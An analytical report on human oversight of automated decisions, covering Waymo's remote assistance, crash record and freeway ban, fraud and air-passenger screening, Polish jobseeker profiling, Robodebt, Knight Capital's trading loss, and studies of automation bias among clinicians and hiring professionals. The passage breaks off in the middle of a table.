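All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote operators help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. One company, Motional, said that obstacles such as parked vehicles accounted for about 90% of its requests for help in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That suggests its software has improved at handling such obstacles, but these percentages don't show the total number of requests.

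The companies design their vehicles to reach a safe state without help. If a Waymo car loses its connection, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, and an Aurora truck can leave the freeway. If a Motional car has a problem that cannot be resolved remotely, it stays where it is until staff arrive.

The system is more vulnerable when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat the dark junctions as four-way stops, but some first requested confirmation from an agent. Waymo later said that the surge of requests caused delays, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Staffing for an average day is therefore not enough, because an event that leaves one car needing help often affects hundreds of others at the same time.

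Agents can also be wrong. The NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it detects the cyclist. But if it asks an agent whether a bus is letting children off because it can't determine this itself, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

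### Waymo's crash record

Remote assistance matters less for safety than how well the cars drive. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a driver. Waymo reports on its safety page that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000.

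The figure for Waymo comes from crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. It includes crashes that other drivers caused. The figure for humans comes from police reports in the same cities. Waymo adjusts the human figure for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

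The advantage varies by place and type of crash. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found a smaller but still large benefit. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, they had more of these crashes than human drivers. Waymo's analysis finds 84% fewer injury crashes there, but it covers a longer period and excludes crashes without injuries, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

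Waymo's data are not yet enough to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars covered. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, which is the most important limitation for what happened in November 2026.

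The figures also reflect remote advice and Waymo's decisions about where its cars may drive, so they cannot show how safe the software would be without human help.

### Closed lanes and a closed freeway

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they might drive into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some had already driven past signs closing freeway ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

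The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder of a freeway to get past police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, the second time that year it had stopped them in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

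On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. Waymo had no software fix by the end of November, so it is keeping its cars off freeways.

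The second recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then hidden from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

These events show that people can stop a fleet much faster than they can correct it. The DMV acted six days after the incident on Route 101, but cars were still entering closed lanes five months after the first recall. NHTSA is also investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, and most of those violations took place after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. A recall is evidence only that a company has acknowledged a fault, so an authority still needs to test the remedy.

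Remote assistance is poorly suited to catching errors that the car's software does not detect. The car requests advice when the software classes a situation as unclear. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing triggers a request, and no remote agent is watching.

### Oversight of the fleet, not of the trip

Waymo's agents don't provide human oversight in the AI Act's sense, because they don't monitor the cars and the cars can reject their advice. Germany's technical supervisors come closer because they can switch off the automated driving. But they don't have to watch continuously, and they could not react in time to a pedestrian who steps into the road.

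People oversee driverless cars as a fleet, through permits and recalls. Waymo and the DMV, for example, noticed a pattern in several incidents and took the cars off the freeways. During a single trip, the car's own braking and ability to stop safely replace the driver's oversight.

The evidence supports this replacement on city streets, where Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. An attentive driver might prevent some of the remaining crashes, but putting a driver back in the car would also bring back inattention and late reactions. There is no comparable evidence for freeways, so the DMV was right not to rely on the record from city streets.

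Like periodic audits, fleet oversight offers little protection if the first mistake is a catastrophe. The DMV was able to act on a pattern before anyone was hurt only because the cars that entered closed lanes hit nobody. Authorities therefore need good evidence before they let a fleet onto a new type of road, and afterwards they need reports of near misses as well as crashes. They should also require companies to disclose how often their cars ask for help and how often the answer is wrong, because a rise in either could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

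## Can people check the output of large-scale data analytics?

Mistakes in mass data processing are harder to notice than a driverless car entering a closed lane, which police officers and other drivers can see. If software approves a payment made with a stolen card or underrates a jobseeker, the database entry looks like any other. There are usually far too many entries for people to read them all, so they check only some, and often let the software select them.

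### A million payments a day

Suppose a bank's software screens a million card payments a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. It flags 10,000 payments as suspicious, and 800 of those are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,800 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

This software is quite good, catching 80% of the frauds and wrongly flagging fewer than 1 in 100 genuine payments. Yet 92% of its flags are false, because genuine payments outnumber frauds by 999 to 1, and even a very small error rate among them produces far more flags than the frauds do.

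Reviewing the 10,000 flags at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or one day's work for 125 full-time reviewers. A large bank could afford that many reviewers, so it can meet the volume condition for flags, but not for all payments.

Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of the frauds and 95% of the genuine payments they see. They release 8,740 genuine payments, which spares thousands of customers a blocked card, and wrongly uphold 460 blocks. The share of blocked payments that are fraudulent rises from 8% to 61%. But the reviewers also release 80 frauds that the software had blocked, so the bank misses 280 frauds a day instead of 200.

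People who review only what a system flags cannot find what it missed. None of the 125 reviewers sees the 200 missed frauds, and hiring another 125 would not change that. The bank could set the software to flag more payments. If it flagged 30,000 and caught 900 frauds, the bank would need 375 reviewers, an extra 250 people to catch 100 more frauds. Some cardholders will find the missed frauds on their statements, but in other kinds of screening there is no customer to report what the software missed.

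The bank also has to count separately how many frauds and how many genuine payments each reviewer recognises. Each reviewer sees 80 payments a day, of which six or seven are fraudulent, so one who released every payment without reading anything would be right 92% of the time.

The AI Act's oversight duties would not apply to this software, because Annex III's entry on credit scoring excludes AI that detects financial fraud.

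### Air passengers

European police forces screen air passengers in much the same way. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send their booking data, known as passenger name records (PNR), to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people and objects, and looks for patterns that investigators have defined in advance. The European Commission (2020) gives examples such as a route longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay. An employee must review every match before the unit passes it to the police or customs.

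In 2019 the software matched 0.59% of passengers, and the units passed on 0.11%. For every million passengers, the software produced 5,900 matches and reviewers dropped about 4,800 of them. In 2018 the rates were 0.25% and 0.04%. One common error is matching a passenger who has the same name as somebody on a list.

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the directive, and the CJEU ruled on the case (C-817/19) on 21 June 2022. The judges noted that at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019 had proved wrong. The Commission's rounded rates for 2019 give a slightly lower figure, about 81%. The judges still upheld the directive because the screening had identified some dangerous passengers, but they held that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human review working properly.

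The ruling therefore requires member states to give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also look for discriminatory results, and the unit must document their work. If a review leaves no reasonable suspicion, the unit may not pass the match on. Where the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer. This goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires only that people be able to override a system.

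The CJEU also ruled that the units may not use self-learning systems that change their own criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review, because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria. The judges added that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had produced a match. The reviewer would then have no reasoning to review, and the passenger could not effectively challenge the result in court. It is less clear how the ruling affects a model that learns from old data and then stays fixed. Such a model doesn't change its own criteria, but it can be just as opaque, so the argument about review applies to it too.

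Figures in the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), the German government's answer to a parliamentary question, show how much work this kind of review takes.

| Germany, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Passengers screened (frequent flyers count more than once) | 176,893,553 |
| Cases from databases | 242,427 |
| Cases from patterns | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 100,406 |
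| Arrests | 1,556 |

Reviewers looked at every case and forwarded about 41%. The unit has 100 posts. If each employee works 220 eight-hour days a year and only reviews cases, they have up to 43 minutes per case. In practice they have less time, because the unit also answered thousands of search requests from other authorities. The software flags only about 1 in 700 passengers, so a small staff can review every match without having to decide each one in 18 seconds.

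The German confirmation rate is about twice the European rate for 2019, but the two are hard to compare. Many German cases concern objects rather than people, and the government has not evaluated what happened after the unit passed those cases on. "Confirmed" means only that the match passed review, not that the passenger had done anything wrong. Most cases are database matches, which a reviewer can check by comparing the name and date of birth with the record. For a pattern match, the reviewer must judge whether an odd itinerary is suspicious, which is much harder. The government does not say how many of the 4,615 pattern cases were confirmed.

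There is also no figure for how many smugglers and terrorists the software missed. The CJEU mentions that such misses are possible but doesn't estimate their number. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, criticised the Commission in a letter for offering so few case studies as evidence for such a vast amount of processing. EDRi, a digital rights network, regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) that the court had let the directive stand. A high rate of discarded matches is some evidence that reviewers do their job, but it doesn't settle whether screening everyone is worthwhile.

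### Jobseekers in Poland

In Polish job centres, by contrast, reviewers hardly ever disagreed with the software. From 2014 to 2019, a program sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. It gave the answer to each of 24 questions a score from 0 to 8. Some answers were already in the files, and an adviser entered the rest during an interview. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of training and subsidised work. Those in profile III, rated furthest from the labour market, could get very little. According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, about 65% of jobseekers were in profile II and 33% in profile III.

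Advisers made the final decision, but *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that they corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* put the share at just under 1%.

The low correction rate is hard to attribute to accurate software, because Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found in internal documents that the labour ministry had tuned the scoring to produce fixed shares of jobseekers in each profile. The ministry originally aimed to put 60% in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%, which it expected to move hundreds of thousands of people. It had done no statistical analysis to make the profiles reflect what people needed, and it had not tried to estimate their chances of finding work. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless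 in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

The advisers' working conditions explain more about why they followed the program's recommendations so often. They mostly lacked time to consider each profile in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The program also required advisers to give a written justification for departing from its recommendation, but not for accepting it. Under the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, a recommendation that advisers follow this often would probably count as a decision in itself.

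Instead of overruling the program, some advisers adjusted the answers they entered until it gave the result they or the jobseeker wanted. They could do this because they knew roughly which answers led to which profile. The official correction rate therefore understates how much influence people had, and the job centres' data became less reliable. An adviser who wants to help someone but finds it risky to overrule the program has a reason to falsify its input, and anyone who later audits the records cannot tell that she did.

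Air-passenger reviewers discard most matches and Polish advisers accepted nearly all profiles, although both made the final decision. Their instructions may explain much of this difference. Reviewers pass on a match only if they find a reason to, whereas a Polish profile took effect unless an adviser found a reason to change it. They also had different questions to answer. A reviewer can establish whether two records with the same name refer to the same person, but no document shows how far someone is from the labour market.

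National institutions, rather than individual advisers, ended the system. The national audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the minister, should have decided which data the system could use, and the government abolished it the following year.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed most human checks from the recovery of welfare payments. The welfare agency had long compared the income people reported every fortnight with the annual income in tax office records. When the figures differed, an officer used to investigate, asking the employer for payslips if necessary. That limited the agency to about 20,000 cases a year. After it automated the process in 2016, it sent up to 20,000 notices a week.

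The software divided a person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose Liam earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other six. His annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat him as having earned that amount in each fortnight for which he had truthfully reported no income, and calculate a debt. To disprove it, Liam would have to find payslips that could be several years old, and if he didn't respond, the debt would still be based on the averaged figure.

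The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. It found the scheme neither fair nor legal, because Australian law bases benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an average doesn't show. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

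A human check would not necessarily have prevented this. In the scheme's first year, before the agency introduced the online system, officers processed the cases and also used averaging. An officer who applies an unlawful formula reaches the same wrong result as the software. The old procedure had included a duty to find out what the person had really earned. Some officers saw the problem. One of them, Colleen Taylor, warned senior managers in early 2017 that the agency was raising false debts, but it kept raising them. People who look at single cases may be the first to notice that a rule is wrong, but they can do little if nobody with power over the system listens.

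### Trades that finish before anyone looks

People have weeks to withdraw a wrong debt notice, but in automated share trading the loss can be complete before a reviewer opens the first case. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new software but failed to install it on one of its eight servers, which ran an old, faulty function instead. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, according to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At that rate of about $10 million a minute, Knight would have lost about $60 million in the six minutes that the bank's reviewers spend on a single suspicious trade.

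Knight had staff on hand who could intervene. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the error, but nobody acted on them because the firm had not designed these messages as alerts. During the 45 minutes, staff did not have time to understand what was wrong, and they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly.

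Financial regulators therefore require controls that work without anyone's judgement. In the EU, rules in force since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to set limits that the software checks before it sends an order. These include the highest and lowest acceptable price, the largest order and the number of messages the software may send. The firm must monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, using a control usually known as a kill switch. Exchanges must also be able to halt trading when prices move sharply.

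An automatic limit blocks excess orders without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. A kill switch depends on a person, but using it is much easier than reviewing the output, because she only has to recognise that something is wrong, not work out what. If someone at Knight had pressed one after two minutes, the loss might have been around $20 million. A kill switch cannot undo trades already made.

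Even a short automatic pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the Chicago exchange's system stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. According to the US regulators' report, the price stabilised and began to recover when trading resumed.

Trading is easier to limit than most data processing because everyone agrees what a loss is, the figures are available immediately, and the firm that sets the limits bears much of the damage itself. But a public agency could set similar limits. Capping debt notices at 1,000 a week until independent staff had checked a sample would have stopped Robodebt's expansion within days, without requiring anyone to review 20,000 cases.

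### What sampling, triage, appeals and statistics can find

Organisations that cannot review everything have several ways to choose what their reviewers check. Each method finds errors that the others miss.

| Method | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing every flag | False alarms | Everything the software did not flag |
| Random sampling | Frequent errors, flagged or not | Rare errors |
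| Triage by uncertainty | Mistakes in borderline cases | Mistakes the software is confident about |
| Review on appeal | Wrong decisions that the person notices and can disprove | Errors in the person's favour; errors she never learns of |
| Error and bias statistics | Faulty rules and unequal treatment of groups | Isolated errors; anything the organisation doesn't measure |

Sampling works well when errors are common. Suppose the Polish job centres had picked 400 jobseekers at random and asked experienced advisers to reassess them without seeing the profile. If the program misjudged 10% of all jobseekers, the sample would have included about 40 misjudged people, and the ministry could have estimated the error rate to within about 3 percentage points.

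A random sample is almost useless for finding the bank's 200 missed frauds. Only 1 in 4,950 unflagged payments is fraudulent, so the bank would have to check nearly 15,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding even one. That would take about 1,480 hours, longer than reviewing all 10,000 flags. The bank does better if it samples the payments that the software almost flagged. Suppose half of the missed frauds are among the 20,000 unflagged payments with the highest scores. Then checking 1,000 of those payments at random would find about five frauds.

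Reviewers would find 80 frauds if they spent the same 100 hours on flags, but the bank can use what it learns from the sample to improve its software. If all five frauds began with a tiny test payment at a petrol station, the bank can train the software to recognise this pattern, and the software may then catch dozens more frauds every day.

**Triage** saves people a great deal of work by directing their time to the cases where the software's output is least certain, such as payments with middling scores.

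Referring difficult cases to a person works only if the software can identify them. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) explains that this often fails because systems are not good at assessing their own limits, and even one that detects high uncertainty may continue if its designers gave it no way to hand the case over. The EDPS wants systems to display how confident they are and to alert an operator to anomalous cases, such as a benefit claim in which the income records contradict the declaration.

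Such an alert might have helped with Robodebt, because the software was built to detect conflicts between two income records. Its designers wrongly treated a conflict as proof of a debt instead of a reason to ask questions. But triage would not help the bank with a new kind of fraud that looks like ordinary shopping, because the software would approve it with high confidence.

**Appeals** can bring in facts that are unavailable to both the software and the reviewer. Liam knows when he lost his job. A customer whose card fails at the till knows that she is the one holding it and will call the bank within minutes. But a passenger whom customs officers search at the airport may never find out that a booking pattern prompted the search. The CJEU therefore requires the authorities to let passengers understand how the criteria work, though not necessarily know them in detail, so that they can decide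 whether to go to court. In Poland, jobseekers had no right to challenge the profile or demand human intervention.

People don't appeal against mistakes in their own favour, so appeals reveal only the errors that harm them. Successful appeals may also leave the system unchanged. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal, decided in several cases that averaging a person's income could not prove a debt. The government did not contest these decisions before a higher body, and the tribunal did not publish decisions made at Carney's level. Those people won, but the agency kept averaging everyone else's income for another two years. An agency that loses the same argument several times should have to stop and examine all similar cases.

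Statistics across many cases can reveal problems that are not visible in any single file. Poland's audit office found that the scoring rules treated women differently from men, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. In Britain in 2020, an algorithm that standardised school exam grades gave about 40% of students lower results than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were hit hardest.

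Courts and regulators have begun to demand such figures. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Slovakia's Constitutional Court held that the law should require additional protection when state agencies assess people automatically, which could include checks of the system's error rate. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Deliveroo partly because it had not verified the accuracy of its automated decisions about riders.

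The German passenger data show how little can be learned from a total alone. Patterns produced 6,831 cases in 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025). In 2025 they produced 4,615, or 32% fewer, although the number of passengers had risen by 15%. Investigators may have made the patterns more precise, so that fewer innocent travellers matched them, or the patterns may have missed more smugglers. The share of all cases that reviewers passed on barely changed, from 42% to 41%, but it doesn't show which explanation is right because most of those cases came from database matches.

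A separate confirmation rate for each pattern would be far more useful. In October 2025 Germany had 83 patterns in use, one of which had been running for almost four years. If reviewers discard 99% of the matches with one pattern and half of the matches with another, the unit should probably drop or rewrite the first. The CJEU already requires the units to review their criteria regularly to reduce false matches, which they can hardly do without these rates. The government could publish the rates without describing the patterns.

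Even these rates would measure only false alarms. To estimate what a system misses, an organisation needs to find out the truth about cases the software let through. Banks eventually get much of this information from customers who report fraud. A customs service can get it by searching a small random sample of passengers who matched no pattern and counting how often it finds something. The drawback is that almost all of those passengers will be innocent, and smuggling may be so rare that the searches find nothing for months. A job centre can offer some jobseekers in profile III the training that the program would deny them and see how many find work. Without such checks, the people in charge can't tell how often the software is wrong, because they know only how often their reviewers disagree with it.

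## Do human reviewers improve decisions?

Human review improves a system's decisions only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Nadia, the benefits caseworker, could still make the decisions worse even if she had an hour for each file instead of seven minutes.

### The correction arithmetic

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 (5%) wrong. A reviewer checks every case, correcting 40% of the wrong decisions (200) but overturning 3% of the right ones (285). The error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%.

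The general formula is:

*error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s*

Human review lowers a system's error rate only if *c*/*s* > (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

| System's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to change a wrong decision than a right one |
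|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

The reviewer in the example is about 13 times more likely to change a wrong decision than a correct one, which is not enough to reduce errors in a system that is wrong 5% of the time. If the provider cuts the system's error rate to 1% and she works as before, her changes raise it to 3.57%. A reviewer who improves a poor system can therefore make a good one worse. The formula weights all errors equally, although some do more harm than others.

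Many experiments show that people make better decisions with AI than without it. This supports giving people AI, but the case for oversight also requires that people improve the AI's decisions. To test this, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with the AI to those the AI makes alone.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. These are averages over very different tasks, and all the experiments predate current models.

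### Hiring and lending

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained software to predict who would do well. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans.

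In the summer of 2023, each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. About a third worked without AI. The others saw the software's grade for each applicant and how much each characteristic contributed to it.

| | Hiring: sums solved by the chosen applicant | Lending: repayment on a loan of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
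| Professionals with the generic AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Always following the generic AI | 64.8 | 119.8 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Always following the fair AI | 61.2 | 114.9 |

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports that professionals choosing between applicants without AI did no better than chance. The AI didn't help them because they mostly ignored it. Even when the software graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

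These professionals showed algorithm aversion, the opposite of the automation bias that Article 14 of the AI Act warns about. Even so, the software's biases affected their decisions. Without AI, they slightly favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians, although the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

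The experiment was a hard test for the reviewers. They had the same facts about each applicant that the software used, with only a score in place of an interview. They never learned whether their choices had turned out well, and several complained about this in interviews afterwards. Adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for a job, and the average participant earned about €5. The researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test the software, so the table may exaggerate the benefit of always following it.

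### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Unlike these professionals, radiologists have years of training in the task they review. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that training protects them. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

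| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these percentages hold for the 40 test images, always accepting the suggestion would have given 28 correct ratings. The very experienced radiologists would have rated between 28 and 29 images correctly, and the inexperienced ones about 25. So only the most experienced group would have done better than accepting every suggestion, and only slightly, even though the supposed product was wrong 30% of the time.

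*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that real products make far fewer errors than this and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers in the study. The study therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

Experience gave more protection in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. But the study had only nine readers, and each percentage comes from 30 readings.

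A missing mark can also mislead reviewers. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) dropped from 71% without AI to 39% with it. So even a reviewer who sees the whole image can miss what the AI fails to flag, like a bank employee who sees only flagged payments.

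In routine use, radiologists with AI can still do better than radiologists without it. The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez also reports, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. The AI-supported group had no more cancers surface between screenings. The trial is much stronger evidence than a laboratory test, but no group had AI alone, so we can't tell from it how much the radiologists contributed.

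### What 45.5% means

In a study of knee scans, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in the same 200 scans twice, two weeks apart, once with AI and once without. Writers on the AI Act sometimes cite the study as proof that oversight fails. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) notes that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance, and concludes that the Act's rule on automation bias cannot prevent such failures.

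That percentage is a share of a small number of errors. The clinicians made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings with AI. In 132 of those mistakes (45.5%), a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. In 833 other readings, a clinician who had been wrong without the AI gave the right answer after seeing a right suggestion. The clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it.

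The clinicians also improved on the AI, which was right in about 91% of cases. They avoided roughly two-thirds of its errors and gave a wrong answer in fewer than 1% of the cases where it was right. They were around 100 times more likely to depart from a wrong suggestion than from a right one, when 10 times would have been enough to improve on the AI's accuracy. Clinicians using the AI thus outperformed both clinicians alone and the AI alone, which is the most demanding of the three goals that Gaube and colleagues set for oversight.

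The AI may not have caused all of the 132 mistakes, because people who read the same scan twice don't always give the same answer. In about 64 other readings, a clinician who had been wrong without the AI gave the right answer despite seeing its wrong suggestion.

The knee study differed from the hiring experiment in several ways that may explain its better result. The clinicians saw the patient's medical history, while the AI analysed only the scan. The screen showed how often the AI had been right at the same level of confidence. Before the test, the researchers also showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the AI completely. The researchers did not test which of these differences mattered.

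Automation bias still affected clinicians at every level of expertise. None of the 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed believed the AI had misled them, so an employer can't measure automation bias by asking its staff.

### Doctors and language models

When an AI marks a spot on a scan, the doctor can inspect that spot. When a language model gives her a diagnosis in fluent prose, checking it may take as much thought as making the diagnosis herself. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the explanation.

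In an early randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, 50 American physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. To explain why access to GPT-4 helped so little, the researchers suggested that the physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

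Other doctors followed a model too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

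No group in that trial worked without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice left the physicians worse off than no advice. Three of the six AI answers were also wrong, a far higher rate than doctors would normally see. But doctors may not be any better at spotting rarer errors, because they have less reason to expect them.

Specialists have done better. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial from 2026, general cardiologists used a model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of its responses, such as a feature of the heart that the scan report did not mention. The cardiologists usually recognised these, and they made fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. However, the trial did not test the model alone. The 6.5% figure also includes only the errors that the cardiologists reported, so it may leave out some they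 overlooked.

Newer models have since surpassed all the ones used in these trials. They will often make fewer errors, which helps patients but makes a reviewer's task harder. The reviewer has to find fewer errors among more correct answers, and each unnecessary correction does more harm relative to the errors the reviewer can fix.

### Do explanations help?

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output, and many designers hope that explanations will show overseers when the output is wrong. Early experiments gave little support for this. In 2021 Jacobs and colleagues had 220 clinicians choose antidepressants for fictional patients, with or without recommendations and several types of explanation. The recommendations did not significantly improve their choices. Wrong recommendations with brief, easily understood explanations led to worse choices than no recommendation.

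In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, clinicians used deliberately biased AI models. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, these models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Explanations reduced the loss only to about 9 points, so they did little to help clinicians recognize a biased model. With a standard model and explanations, accuracy rose by more than 4 points.

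A later study of chest X-rays compared two types of explanation. A local explanation highlights the part of the image that influenced the AI, whereas a global one shows similar images from earlier cases. Figures published by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, show how much depended on the advice itself:

| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
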